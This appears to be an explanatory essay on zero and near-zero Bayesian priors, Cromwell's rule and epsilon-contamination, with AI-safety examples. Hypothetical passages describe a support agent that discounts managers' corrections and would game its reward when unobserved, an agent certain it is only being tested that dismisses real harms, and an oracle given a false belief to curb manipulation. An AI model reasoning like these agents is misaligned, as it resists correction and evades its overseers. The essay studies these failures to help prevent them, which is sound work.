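# Keeping AI agents able to recover from hypotheses they assigned near-zero probability

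## How an agent can lose the ability to learn that it is wrong

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Bayesian probability theory gives a standard account of how an agent should learn. The agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis it considers, called the prior. When evidence arrives, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability for each hypothesis, called the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. Current AI systems do not keep an explicit list of hypotheses and probabilities, so the Bayesian agent is an idealisation, but it is useful because its mistakes are easy to trace.

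An agent that assigns probability zero to a true hypothesis can never correct the mistake, whatever it sees, and one that assigns a probability very close to zero may need more evidence than it will ever get. This hardly matters for most hypotheses, but an agent that has ruled out the possibility that its own goal is wrong, or that its situation is not what it seems, has no reason to accept correction.

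### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1/5 is the same as odds of 1 to 4. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Turing (2015) called the fraction on the right the "factor" in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that stayed secret for decades. Statisticians now call it the likelihood ratio or the Bayes factor. In Turing's made-up example, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two in three of those men die in bed, compared with one in four of the others. For a man who died in bed, the prior odds of heart failure are 1/4, the factor is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3, and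 the posterior odds are 2/3, a probability of 40%.

Suppose somebody had ruled out heart failure from the start. The prior odds are 0, and 8/3 times 0 is 0. Neither a family history of heart disease nor an autopsy can change that. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point, that odds of 0 to 1 multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still 0 to 1. Certainty that a hypothesis is true has the same effect, because it gives every alternative a probability of zero.

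An agent that strictly follows Bayes' rule can never raise a hypothesis's probability from zero, but agents that form beliefs in other ways may be able to. Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, ran two decision experiments in which people's judgements seemed to move away from zero when Bayes' rule would have kept them there. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A reasoner using this method can give such a statement probability zero for a while and still recover.

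### Counting evidence in bits

Multiplying factors is awkward over long runs of evidence, so Turing added their logarithms instead. *Weight of Evidence*, a survey by Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, states that initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds. Turing measured weight of evidence in decibans. The more common unit today is the bit, which is about three decibans. The number of bits an observation supplies for one hypothesis over another is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first to its probability under the second. One bit doubles the odds, and ten bits multiply them by 1,024.

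Turing added two more facts about the dead man: his father had died of heart failure (a factor of 12/5) and his bedroom was on the ground floor (a factor of 10). If the three facts are independent under each hypothesis, their factors multiply to 64, which is 6 bits. Adding the prior odds of 1/4, or −2 bits, gives 4 bits, or odds of 16 to 1 that his heart killed him.

The same calculation shows how much evidence it takes to overcome a very small prior. A hypothesis with a prior of one in a million starts at odds of 1 to 999,999. Twenty bits of evidence in its favour multiply those odds by 1,048,576, making them slightly better than even. A prior of one in a trillion is a million times smaller, but reaching the same odds takes only about twice as much evidence, or forty bits.

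| Prior probability | Bits to reach even odds | Bits to reach 99% | Throws of a loaded die to reach even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 84 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 26.6 | 168 |
| 1 in a trillion | 39.9 | 46.5 | 336 |
| 0 | no finite number | no finite number | never |

The last column converts bits into waiting time, using an example from Good in which a die is either fair or loaded to show a six one third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and each other face multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is loaded, a throw yields about 0.12 bits of evidence on average, so the one-in-a-million hypothesis needs around 168 throws to reach even odds. Going from even odds to near-certainty takes little evidence by comparison, as the third column shows. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point with a lottery in *How Much Evidence Does It Take*.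 A ticket with one chance in about 131 million needs 27 bits to reach an even chance of being the winner, and 34 bits to reach about 99%.

Twenty bits of evidence can also arrive all at once. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Xu puts the prior odds of a stranger being called Mark Xu at perhaps one in a million, yet most people who hear him give his name would then bet on it at 20 to 1. Hearing it gave them about 24 bits of evidence. During the war, Turing guessed that there was a 1 in 5,000,000 chance that a cipher had a rule putting two particular letters in the 17th and 18th places of every message. Three messages with those letters in those places, each 676 times as probable under the rule as by luck, raised the odds to about 60 to 1 in favour.

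An agent can recover from a tiny prior if its observations carry enough bits of evidence, which depends on what else could have produced them. Marcello Herreshoff, in a discussion of Xu's essay, imagined that one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forged driving licence. The real Mark Xu and the thief would show identical licences, so the factor between the two hypotheses is 1. That is zero bits of evidence, and looking again adds nothing. Confidence based on driving licences alone therefore can't exceed 99.9%. An agent that gives a hypothesis a small prior is in serious trouble when a rival it finds much more plausible explains the evidence equally well.

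### Log loss

Logarithms also give a way to score forecasts. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, describes the probabilist Bruno de Finetti's idea of asking a person for the probability x of an event and giving them a penalty once the outcome is known. De Finetti's penalty was quadratic, (x − 1)² if the event happens and x² if it does not. Log loss instead uses minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, the penalty is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2 and 3 bits if it was 1/8.

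The choice of penalty matters a lot for forecasts near zero. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of one in a million, another gives it zero, and the event happens. Their quadratic penalties are almost the same, at 0.999998 and 1, but their log losses are about 20 bits and infinity. Under log loss, no later success can make up for a forecast of zero that turns out wrong, just as under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

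These bits are closely related to bits of evidence but are a different quantity, and some readers of Yudkowsky's essay complained that it conflated the two. If we treat two hypotheses as forecasters of the same observations, the first's total log loss minus the second's equals the bits of evidence that the observations provide for the second over the first.

### Cromwell's rule

An agent's hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses to which its prior gives nonzero probability. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, shows what happens when the class is too small. A scientist is about to watch a long sequence of ones and zeros and is certain that it behaves like the tosses of a fair coin. The first hundred symbols are all zeros. The scientist still gives the next symbol a probability of one half of being a 1, which is consistent with the rules of probability. The fair-coin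 hypothesis has a log loss of 100 bits over the run, while the hypothesis "always zero" has a log loss of zero. That difference would have raised "always zero" to even odds from a prior of about one in 10³⁰. But the scientist gave it a prior of zero, so its probability stays at zero however many zeros appear.

Lindley then widened the class in steps, each of which exposed a defect in the class before it. If the scientist allows the coin any bias, the hundred zeros change the forecast as they should, but a sequence that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 still leaves the forecast for the next symbol at about a half. If the scientist also lets each symbol's probability depend on the previous symbol, the forecast can handle alternation but still has trouble with a repeating pattern of 011.

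The scientist also cannot notice this by examining their own beliefs. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Lindley cites a theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid that every Bayesian is calibrated with probability one, but that probability is the Bayesian's own. The believer in the fair coin is sure of being well calibrated because they are sure that a hundred zeros will not turn up.

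Lindley's remedy was an extra axiom that no possibility should be given a probability of zero. He suggested calling it Cromwell's rule. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* traces the name to a letter Oliver Cromwell wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650, urging it not to support the return of Charles II and asking its members to "think it possible you may be mistaken". In his best-known illustration, from the textbook *Making Decisions*, Lindley advises the reader to keep some probability, even if only one in a million, that the moon is made of green cheese. Otherwise, even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change the reader's mind.

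The rule covers only empirical claims. Someone who has calculated the millionth digit of π, for example, may properly assign probability zero to the other nine digits. Lindley stated the rule for quantities with finitely many possible values, where an agent can always obey it. It is harder to establish whether an agent can avoid assigning probability zero in general.

### A correction and a test

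An AI agent handles customer support, and its reward function, the rule that scores outcomes and so defines what the agent pursues, counts the tickets it closes. The company wanted customers' problems solved and took closed tickets as a fair measure of that. A manager then tells the agent to reopen forty tickets that it closed without helping anybody. Either the reward function is wrong or the manager is. If the agent gives probability 1 to "my reward function is right", it must conclude that the manager is wrong, and it will conclude the same about a second manager who objects. If the agent is also trying to learn the human error rate η, the probability that a human objects to an action that was right, it counts every correction as another such error. Its estimate of η rises each time, and it learns to trust least the people who correct it most often.

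An agent that gives one chance in a million to its reward function being wrong can still learn from corrections. If η is 1/10, human errors are independent of one another, and a human would certainly object to a wrong reward function, then each correction is ten times as probable if the reward function is wrong as if it is right. Each correction therefore provides 3.3 bits of evidence, and six bring the agent to even odds. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since managers at one company tend to share misunderstandings, which makes a sixth objection weaker evidence than the first. How much weaker depends on the agent's model of human error. No number of corrections would change the belief of the agent that began certain its reward function was right.

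Certainty about being in a test works in a similar way. Developers test AI agents on staged tasks, with invented companies and customers, before anything real depends on them. If the support agent is certain that its current task is staged, a customer whose address is "123 Example Street" fits that belief, but so does one with an ordinary address and a long, untidy complaint, because a careful developer would have written one. If a refund empties somebody's bank account, the agent assumes the account is fake. An agent certain that its task is real assumes that someone was too lazy to type the real address when it sees "123 Example Street". That mistake is usually less dangerous, because treating a staged customer as a real one rarely hurts anyone.

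An agent that has kept an open mind also gets little evidence about whether it is being tested. A manager who objects to a bad reward function wants the agent to notice, but a developer who builds a test generally tries to keep the agent from telling the staged task from a real one. Each giveaway the developer removes moves the factor closer to 1 and the bits of evidence closer to zero, much as with the perfect forgery. An agent that starts with a one-in-a-million probability on "this is real" could work through a great many real tasks without getting near even odds.

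Each of these agents could recover more easily if it had set aside some probability, usually written ε, for the hypothesis it now dismisses. Cromwell's rule requires only that ε be more than zero, and Lindley's figure of one in a million for the moon was only an illustration. With a larger ε, the agent needs fewer bits of evidence to recover from a mistake. But a larger ε also takes probability away from hypotheses that may well be true, so the agent forecasts a little worse when they are, and it may hesitate over a reward function that was fine. There is also no obvious limit to the number of hypotheses that could be given a share. The problem is to decide how much probability an agent should reserve, for which hypotheses, and what losses to accept in exchange.

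## Zero probability, very small probability and missing hypotheses

An agent can neglect a hypothesis in different ways, and the remedy depends on which. For example, the customer-support agent could give the hypothesis that its reward function counts the wrong thing a probability of zero, or of one in a trillion. It could also be unable to represent this hypothesis at all, because its model of the world includes customers, tickets and managers but treats the reward function as something fixed that cannot be wrong.

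Managers' objections can eventually persuade only the agent that started at one in a trillion. A developer can repair the agent that assigned zero by replacing the zero with a positive number, because that agent already has everything else it needs, including an estimate of how probable an objection would be if the hypothesis were true. The agent that cannot express the hypothesis has no number to replace, so someone has to add the hypothesis to its model first, which is harder.

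Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, argues that an agent has an opinion even about possibilities it has left out. His example is a poker player who considers every hand an opponent could hold from the standard 52 cards, but no hand containing the "countess of clovers". The probabilities of the listed hands have to add up to 1, which leaves zero for "none of the above". The player has therefore given every unlisted possibility a probability of zero without considering any of them.

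Rounding can also turn a very small probability into zero. The standard 64-bit number format cannot represent positive values much below 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. If a program halves a hypothesis's probability after each observation, it will store exactly zero after a little over a thousand observations, and the probability will stay at zero under Bayes' rule. Programmers can avoid this by storing the probability's logarithm instead.

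### Absolute continuity

A Bayesian agent will learn to predict its observations if and only if it gives positive probability to every event that has a positive probability of happening. Formally, the true process μ, which generates the observations, must be absolutely continuous with respect to the agent's overall forecast ρ, meaning that every event A with ρ(A) = 0 also has μ(A) = 0. Both μ and ρ are probability distributions over endless sequences of observations, and ρ averages the forecasts of all the agent's hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities.

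David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that an agent meeting this condition comes to agree with the true process. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer later proved the converse, and *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) states both results. Agreement here means that the total variation distance between the agent's probabilities and the true ones shrinks to zero with probability one as observations accumulate. After each observation, this distance is the largest gap between the agent's probability and the true probability for any event, including events in the far future.

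Giving the true process some positive prior weight w is sufficient because the agent's forecast ρ then contains w times the true forecast μ. So ρ(A) is at least w × μ(A) for every event A, and if ρ(A) is zero, μ(A) must be zero too. This holds whether w is one in ten or one in a trillion, and whatever the agent's other hypotheses are.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose an event has a true probability of 1/10 and the agent gives it zero. As evidence arrives, the agent will keep giving it zero. The true probability will rise and fall, but its average over all the evidence that might arrive stays at 1/10, so the gap is not guaranteed to close. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is necessary using a sequence of events whose probabilities shrink to zero for the agent while their true probabilities stay above a fixed positive level.

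The condition does not limit how long learning takes. An agent that gives the truth one chance in a trillion satisfies it, even if learning the truth would take more evidence than the agent ever gets. The condition applies to events the agent might observe, not to the hypotheses it uses to explain them, so an agent can give the true hypothesis probability zero and still satisfy the condition if another hypothesis in its class makes the same predictions.

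Absolute continuity is too strict a condition for many purposes. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) shows that no agent can satisfy it for every possible bias of a coin. If a coin lands heads one third of the time, the event "the long-run share of heads is exactly 1/3" has a true probability of 1. An agent that starts with its probability spread evenly over all biases will always give that event probability zero. Yet its forecast of heads on the next toss approaches 1/3, which is all that most agents would need. *Compatible Measures and Merging* gives a weaker condition, under which an agent's forecasts of the near future become accurate at nearly all times. An agent can meet this condition without absolute continuity, for instance if its prior is spread around the truth.

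Whatever the prior, some processes cannot be learned even in this weaker sense. For any forecaster of zeros and ones, one can build a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which the forecaster assigns the lower probability. The forecaster then loses at least one bit per symbol, which is no better than predicting one half every time. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* uses this construction to show that no forecaster can learn to predict every process. A developer can choose which processes an agent is able to learn, but cannot make it able to learn all of them.

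### The argument for regularity

Philosophers have defended a more general version of Cromwell's rule called regularity, the principle that a rational agent gives probability zero only to impossibilities. Abner Shimony and John Kemeny argued for it in 1955 under the name "strict coherence", and Brian Skyrms and David Lewis defended it in 1980.

Whether it is irrational to give a possibility zero probability depends largely on what counts as possible. Hájek's *Staying Regular?* considers several readings. "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no law of logic, but nobody is irrational for giving it zero. It is possible in a stronger sense that no thinking thing exists, but an agent considering the question can safely give that zero as well. Hájek thinks the most plausible reading covers "live" possibilities, roughly those the agent is not certain are false.

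Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, breaks the main arguments for regularity into numbered premises. The argument that matters most here comes from Lewis and Skyrms. Lewis wrote that an agent without regularity would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Slightly condensed, Easwaran's version runs:

1. If A has probability zero, then "A and B" has probability zero.
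2. When an agent learns B, its new probability for A is its old probability for A given B.
3. The probability of A given B is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B.
4. So if A has probability zero, no evidence can make the agent confident of A.
5. For a reasonable agent and any live possibility A, some evidence would make the agent confident of A.
6. So a reasonable agent does not give any live possibility probability zero.

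Easwaran rejects premise 3. The ratio has no value when B has probability zero, and several mathematicians and philosophers, including Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi, have treated conditional probability as a basic quantity instead of defining it as a ratio. If someone throws a dart at random at a line running from 0 to 1, the chance that it lands exactly on 1/2 is zero. But an agent that learns it landed on either 1/2 or 1/4 can reasonably give 1/2 a probability of one half. So an agent can raise a hypothesis's probability above zero if the evidence also had probability zero.

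A defender of regularity might answer that nobody ever learns anything so precise. Easwaran replies that keeping the probability at zero would then not be stubborn, because nobody would ever get the evidence that ought to change it.

This works for exact points on a line, but it doesn't help the support agent. A manager's objection is ordinary evidence with a positive probability, so the ratio in premise 3 is defined and equals zero. The size of the line forces each point on it to have probability zero, but nothing similar applies to that hypothesis. The stubbornness argument may not justify regularity for every possibility, but its conclusion still looks right for hypotheses like this one.

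Skyrms also gave an argument from betting. An agent that gives A probability zero should regard $0 as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if A is true. If it sells the bet at that price, it can lose a dollar and cannot gain anything. Easwaran replies that, given its probabilities, an agent should sell above the fair price and buy below it, but at exactly that price it can decline to sell because it might lose and cannot win.

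The remaining argument is that an agent's probabilities should distinguish what is possible from what is impossible. If the agent gives zero both to the dart landing on 1/2 and to a contradiction, its probabilities seem to treat the two alike. Easwaran answers that probabilities are only part of a description of what the agent believes. The description also includes a list of live possibilities, which contains the dart landing on 1/2 but not the contradiction.

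Moving the distinction out of the numbers has a drawback. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, considers agents whose probabilities are real numbers and who judge which event is more likely using only those numbers and which events contain which others. He shows that this account, together with an assumption about conditional probability, is inconsistent with allowing two particular rankings of the outcomes of a lottery over all the whole numbers. He thinks it at least plausible that a rational agent could hold either ranking.

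### Too many possibilities

A more basic problem with regularity is that there can be too many possibilities for all of them to have positive probability. In any set of mutually exclusive outcomes, at most ten can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. Every outcome with positive probability meets one of these thresholds, and only finitely many meet each one, so the outcomes with positive probability can be put in a single numbered list. The points on a line cannot be listed this way, so almost every point gets zero however the agent distributes its probability.

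Suppose a lottery draws one whole number. An agent can't give every number the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1 after finitely many numbers. It can give the numbers probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but then it treats some numbers as more likely than others.

Easwaran points out that the exact value of a physical constant raises the same problem as the imaginary darts and lotteries. Measurements leave a range of values open, and each value in that range must have a probability smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n.

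Lewis and Skyrms proposed giving such possibilities infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. They relied on the hyperreals, a number system Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s that includes infinitesimals and obeys the ordinary rules of arithmetic. In 1969, Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg showed how to use the hyperreals to assign a positive probability to every point where the dart could land.

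Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that the probability of a fair coin landing heads forever is zero rather than infinitesimal. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever, starting at second 1, and someone else does the same with another fair coin, starting at second 2. Let p be the probability that the first coin always lands heads. The second coin differs only in starting later, so its probability of always landing heads should also be p. The first coin's tosses from second 2 onward happen at the same times as the second coin's, so the probability that they all land heads should be p as well. But for the first coin to always land heads, its opening toss must also land heads, which has a probability of one half. So p equals half of p, which means p is zero, because no other number, including an infinitesimal, equals half of itself.

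In *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, Howson (2017) says that Williamson was wrong to conclude that regularity fails. On Howson's corrected version of the argument, regularity holds, but a basic property of shifts in sequences of coin tosses fails. A defender of regularity can accept this argument, but must then give up the natural idea that starting the tosses a second later makes no difference to the probability of the outcome.

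Another objection to regularity is based on the number of possibilities, not on any symmetry between coins. Pruss (2012), in *cardinality and bayesian regularity*, proved that if there are enough possibilities compared with the number of values a probability can take, at least one possibility gets probability zero. Hájek describes the result as an arms race. Defenders of regularity can add infinitesimals to the available values, but their opponents can respond with a larger set of possibilities. By Pruss's theorem, the opponents can always choose a set large enough that some possibility gets zero.

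Easwaran doubts that a physical agent could have infinitesimal probabilities. He assumes that an agent's probabilities depend on physical facts, and that ordinary real numbers can describe those facts. Turning such a description into an infinitesimal hyperreal would require a function whose existence cannot be proved in standard set theory without the axiom of choice, and he finds it implausible that an agent's beliefs depend on its physical state through such a function. He grants that his assumptions are open to dispute, and his argument does not rule out some simpler systems of infinitesimals.

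An agent with an infinitesimal prior satisfies regularity, but in practice it is no more able to recover from a mistake than an agent with a prior of zero. Any finite number of bits of evidence multiplies the odds by a finite amount, so infinitesimal odds stay infinitesimal. Easwaran makes the general point that only evidence that was itself almost impossible can make an agent confident of something it thought almost impossible.

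Hájek also argues that a rational agent may assign no probability, not even zero, to some live possibilities. For example, several philosophers hold that someone deciding what to do cannot assign probabilities to their own choices. In another argument, summarised by Greco, Hájek objects that regularity ruins decision theory. Some coherent hypotheses involve gambles with infinite expected value. If the agent must give each of these hypotheses a positive probability, every option will have an infinite or undefined expected value.

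Hájek also sees a problem with zero probabilities. Suppose an agent is offered a free ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart lands exactly on 1/2. The ticket's expected value is zero, so under the standard theory taking it is no better than refusing it, though taking it is plainly better. He concludes that the standard theory needs revising, starting with the definition of conditional probability.

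Greco objects that regularity is too demanding for any agent with limited computing power. There are so many coherent hypotheses that an agent that kept a probability for each could never finish updating them. He thinks a limited agent should work with a small model and be ready to replace it. This objection seems to me the most serious for AI agents, because it applies even when every set of possibilities is finite. It doesn't justify giving zero probability to "my reward function is wrong", because that single hypothesis adds little to the model. But it does mean that developers can't protect an agent by telling it to give every hypothesis some probability.

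### Reasoners that are unsure of mathematics

The agents discussed so far have perfect knowledge of logic, but a real agent may be unsure, for example, whether a program will ever stop running. *Logical Induction* describes a method that lets a reasoner recover from temporarily assigning probability zero, and also includes a theorem about which probabilities can stay at zero.

The method works like a market. Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each mathematical statement, and the price serves as its probability for that statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell at these prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if it could gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. A reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit is called a logical inductor, and *Logical Induction* proves that a computer program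 can be one.

Under the non-dogmatism theorem, if a logical inductor's axioms neither prove nor disprove a statement, the probability it assigns to that statement converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The minimum distance from 0 and 1 depends on the statement's complexity.

A simple trading strategy shows roughly why. Suppose the price sank towards zero. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it held would grow without limit. Since no proof ever rules the statement out, each share might still be worth $1. The trader would have exploited the reasoner, which is impossible. (The full proof uses traders that adjust their orders smoothly as prices change.)

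A temporary zero does no lasting damage because a trader can make only a limited profit from a limited number of bad days. The reasoner also does not have to calculate tomorrow's price by multiplying today's, as Bayes' rule would require.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that a reasoner with non-dogmatic beliefs can suppose that an unsettled statement is true and work out a coherent set of beliefs from it, whereas a reasoner that gave the statement probability zero may have trouble doing so. But the theorem describes the reasoner's probabilities in the limit and doesn't bound how long they take to converge. It also covers only statements that the reasoner can write down.

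### The agent that could not believe in Kennedy's assassination

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has examined how much harm a prior of zero does by imagining an agent that gives probability zero to the assassination of John F. Kennedy. If the agent were in charge of Kennedy's security in Dallas, it would send the Secret Service home because it would believe there was nothing to guard against.

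After the shooting, the agent has to explain away all the evidence that Kennedy was killed. It concludes that the films are fake, the witnesses are deluded and the body is a double's. It infers an enormous conspiracy, which must also be behind the popular conspiracy theories, since in all of them somebody killed Kennedy.

The agent then investigates, but nobody confesses and it finds no forgery. It concludes that the conspirators are extremely thorough, and it begins to expect the next piece of evidence to point to an assassination too, because people who have faked this much so well will probably keep faking evidence.

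Suppose an agent assigns zero probability to Lee Harvey Oswald having shot President Kennedy. With enough investigation, the agent will find even a perfect conspiracy harder to believe than a miracle, such as Oswald missing and the president's head exploding at that moment from unrelated natural causes. The agent looks for other miracles and finds none, so it concludes that a single, unrepeatable miracle happened and left no physical trace. From then on it expects almost exactly what everybody else expects.

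To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose that conspirators would leave a visible flaw in one document in a hundred, and that a miracle would leave none. Each flawless document then multiplies the odds of a miracle against a conspiracy by 100/99. If the agent initially thought a miracle a trillion times less likely than a conspiracy, it would think them equally likely after about 2,750 flawless documents. By then, the probability it assigned to a flaw in the next document would have halved from 1% to 0.5%, and it would keep falling towards zero with more flawless documents.

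Absolute continuity explains this recovery. The agent gives the true hypothesis zero probability, but it gives some probability to a miracle that leads to the same future observations as the truth, so its forecasts can become accurate. If its hypothesis class had contained conspiracies but no miracles, it would have kept expecting a confession.

Believing the miracle would still affect the agent's decisions. The standard story and the miracle predict the same archives, but they have different implications for what would have saved Kennedy. Someone who believes the standard story and is planning the next president's motorcade would conclude that open cars are dangerous. The agent would not, because a roof does not stop a head from exploding by itself. The agent would also have voted to acquit Oswald of murder if he had lived to stand trial.

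The support agent could end up in the same position. Suppose it is certain that its reward function is right and comes to believe that managers have a stubborn prejudice against closing tickets early. It can then predict their objections as well as an agent that thinks the managers are correct, so a developer who tested only forecasts couldn't tell the two agents apart. But the agent that agrees with the managers stops closing tickets early, while this one has a reason to do it when no manager is looking.

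Armstrong has also proposed deliberately giving an AI a false belief. In one of his designs, an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) believes that nobody will ever read its answer, so it has nothing to gain by wording the answer to manipulate the reader.

The false belief must change what the oracle expects after the moment of reading but leave its beliefs about everything before that moment almost unchanged, or its answers will be wrong. Armstrong solves this by making the reading depend on a random event, such as whether noise on a wire destroys the message. The oracle can then believe that the noise will destroy this message without believing anything odd about the world that produced it.

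The design fails if the oracle can work out what the noise in the wire depends on. Suppose it discovers that the noise depends on the temperature of the room. Because it is certain that the message will be lost, it now infers something false about the temperature, and the error can spread to its beliefs about anything related to the temperature. To prevent this, the chance of losing the message must be the same in every past the oracle considers realistic. That is much harder to guarantee than what the Kennedy agent needed, which was only a world complicated enough to contain some explanation for what it saw, because the oracle may understand the wire better than its designers do.

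Once somebody reads the message, the oracle, like the Kennedy agent, is certain of something that has turned out to be false. Armstrong would then reset it. A developer could not use the same method to restrain an agent that has to keep running, because the agent might gradually find its own equivalent of the miracle and go back to predicting the world as it is.

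## Mixing a prior with a small share of another distribution

A developer can keep an agent from ruling out a hypothesis by mixing its prior with a small share of a second distribution that gives the hypothesis more weight. Statisticians call this ε-contamination. The new prior π is

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where π₀ is the base prior, which the agent would otherwise use, q is the contaminant, and ε is the share of probability that goes to the contaminant. Suppose the customer-support agent's base prior gives zero probability to "my reward function is wrong". If the contaminant gives this hypothesis a probability of one half and ε is 1%, the mixed prior gives it 0.5%.

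The term "contaminant" for the distribution a developer deliberately adds to the prior goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, who used the formula in 1964 to describe measurements of which a fraction ε contain gross errors. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, credits Huber with first applying it to priors, in 1973, and Good with the earlier idea that vague prior knowledge calls for a class of priors rather than a single one. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, treat ε as the amount of error that a statistician thinks possible in the base prior.

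The term now has three meanings:

- One mixed prior. The developer picks a single contaminant, and the agent updates the mixture by Bayes' rule. Statisticians who run clinical trials use such priors when the results of earlier trials may not apply to a new one.
- A set of priors. The statistician fixes ε but not the contaminant, and calculates how far the posterior could move as the contaminant varies.
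- Contaminated data. Here π₀ and q are distributions of observations, not of hypotheses, and a fraction ε of the observations come from q.

### The posterior of a mixed prior

After an agent with a mixed prior sees evidence x, its posterior is a weighted average of the posteriors it would have had with the base prior alone and with the contaminant alone. The weights depend on how well the base prior and the contaminant each predicted x.

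To derive this, let b be the probability that the base prior as a whole gave to x. This is the average of the probabilities that the individual hypotheses gave to x, weighted by π₀. Let c be the same average weighted by q. (If x is a measurement on a continuous scale, b and c are probability densities.) Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability f that the hypothesis gave to x, then divides by the total over all hypotheses. For a hypothesis h, the product is

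(1 − ε)π₀(h)f + εq(h)f

For an agent with only the base prior, Bayes' rule gives π₀(h | x) = π₀(h)f / b, so π₀(h)f equals b × π₀(h | x). In the same way, q(h)f equals c × q(h | x). The total over all hypotheses is (1 − ε)b + εc. Dividing by it gives

π(h | x) = (1 − w) π₀(h | x) + w q(h | x), where w = εc / ((1 − ε)b + εc)

Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) give this formula in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*. Gupta (2008) notes in *Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models* that the posterior mean, the agent's best estimate of a quantity, is a weighted average with the same weights.

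The odds on the contaminant start at ε to 1 − ε, and the evidence multiplies them by c/b. So the agent treats "the contaminant is the better guide" as one more hypothesis and gains log₂(c/b) bits of evidence for it. If the base prior gave h zero probability, the formula's first term is always zero, and the posterior for h is w q(h | x), which comes entirely from the contaminant.

For example, an agent might be estimating a quantity from an instrument whose noise has variance 1. Its base prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, so it is about 95% sure that the quantity lies between −2 and 2. The contaminant is also normal with mean 0, but its variance is 100 (a standard deviation of 10). The reserve ε is 1%.

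The forecast for a reading includes the noise, so its variance is 2 under the base prior and 101 under the contaminant. After a reading, the estimate would be half the reading under the base prior alone and 100/101 of it under the contaminant alone.

A reading of 1 has a density of 0.220 under the base prior and 0.040 under the contaminant, so the contaminant's weight falls from 1% to about 0.2% and the estimate stays near 0.50. A reading of 6 has a density of 0.000035 under the base prior and 0.033 under the contaminant, which is 954 times as high. This ratio, equal to 9.9 bits of evidence, raises the contaminant's odds from 1 to 99 to nearly 10 to 1, a weight of about 91%. The estimate is then the weighted average of 3.0 from the base prior (9%) and 5.94 from the contaminant (91%), or about 5.7.

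| Reading | Weight of the contaminant | Estimate with the base prior alone | Estimate with the mixed prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 6.7% | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 39% | 2.50 | 3.47 |
| 6 | 91% | 3.00 | 5.66 |
| 7 | 99.6% | 3.50 | 6.92 |

With the base prior alone, the agent moves its estimate halfway to the reading, even when the reading is extreme. With the mixed prior, it does almost the same for ordinary readings but moves almost all the way to a very surprising one. The two components have equal weight at a reading of about 5.2, and for readings near that value the posterior has two peaks. After a reading of 5, the peaks are near 2.5 and 4.95, so the estimate of 3.47 is a poor summary of what the agent believes.

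If the base prior is right, the reserve adds at most 0.0145 bits to the total log loss, however many readings arrive.

### Choosing the contaminant

The choice of contaminant matters as much as the size of ε. In the next table, ε stays at 1% and the reading stays at 6, and only the contaminant changes.

| Contaminant's mean | Contaminant's standard deviation | Weight after a reading of 6 | Estimate |
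| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1 | 98.8% | 5.96 |
| 0 | 2 | 59% | 4.05 |
| 0 | 10 | 91% | 5.66 |
| 0 | 100 | 54% | 4.61 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 3.31 |
| −6 | 1 | under one in a trillion | 3.00 |

Reserving probability for a contaminant helps only if the contaminant gives reasonable probability to what actually happens. A contaminant centred at −6 doesn't help, because it makes a reading of 6 even more surprising than the base prior does. Increasing ε to 0.5 wouldn't fix this, since the contaminant's weight after the reading would still be only about two in a trillion.

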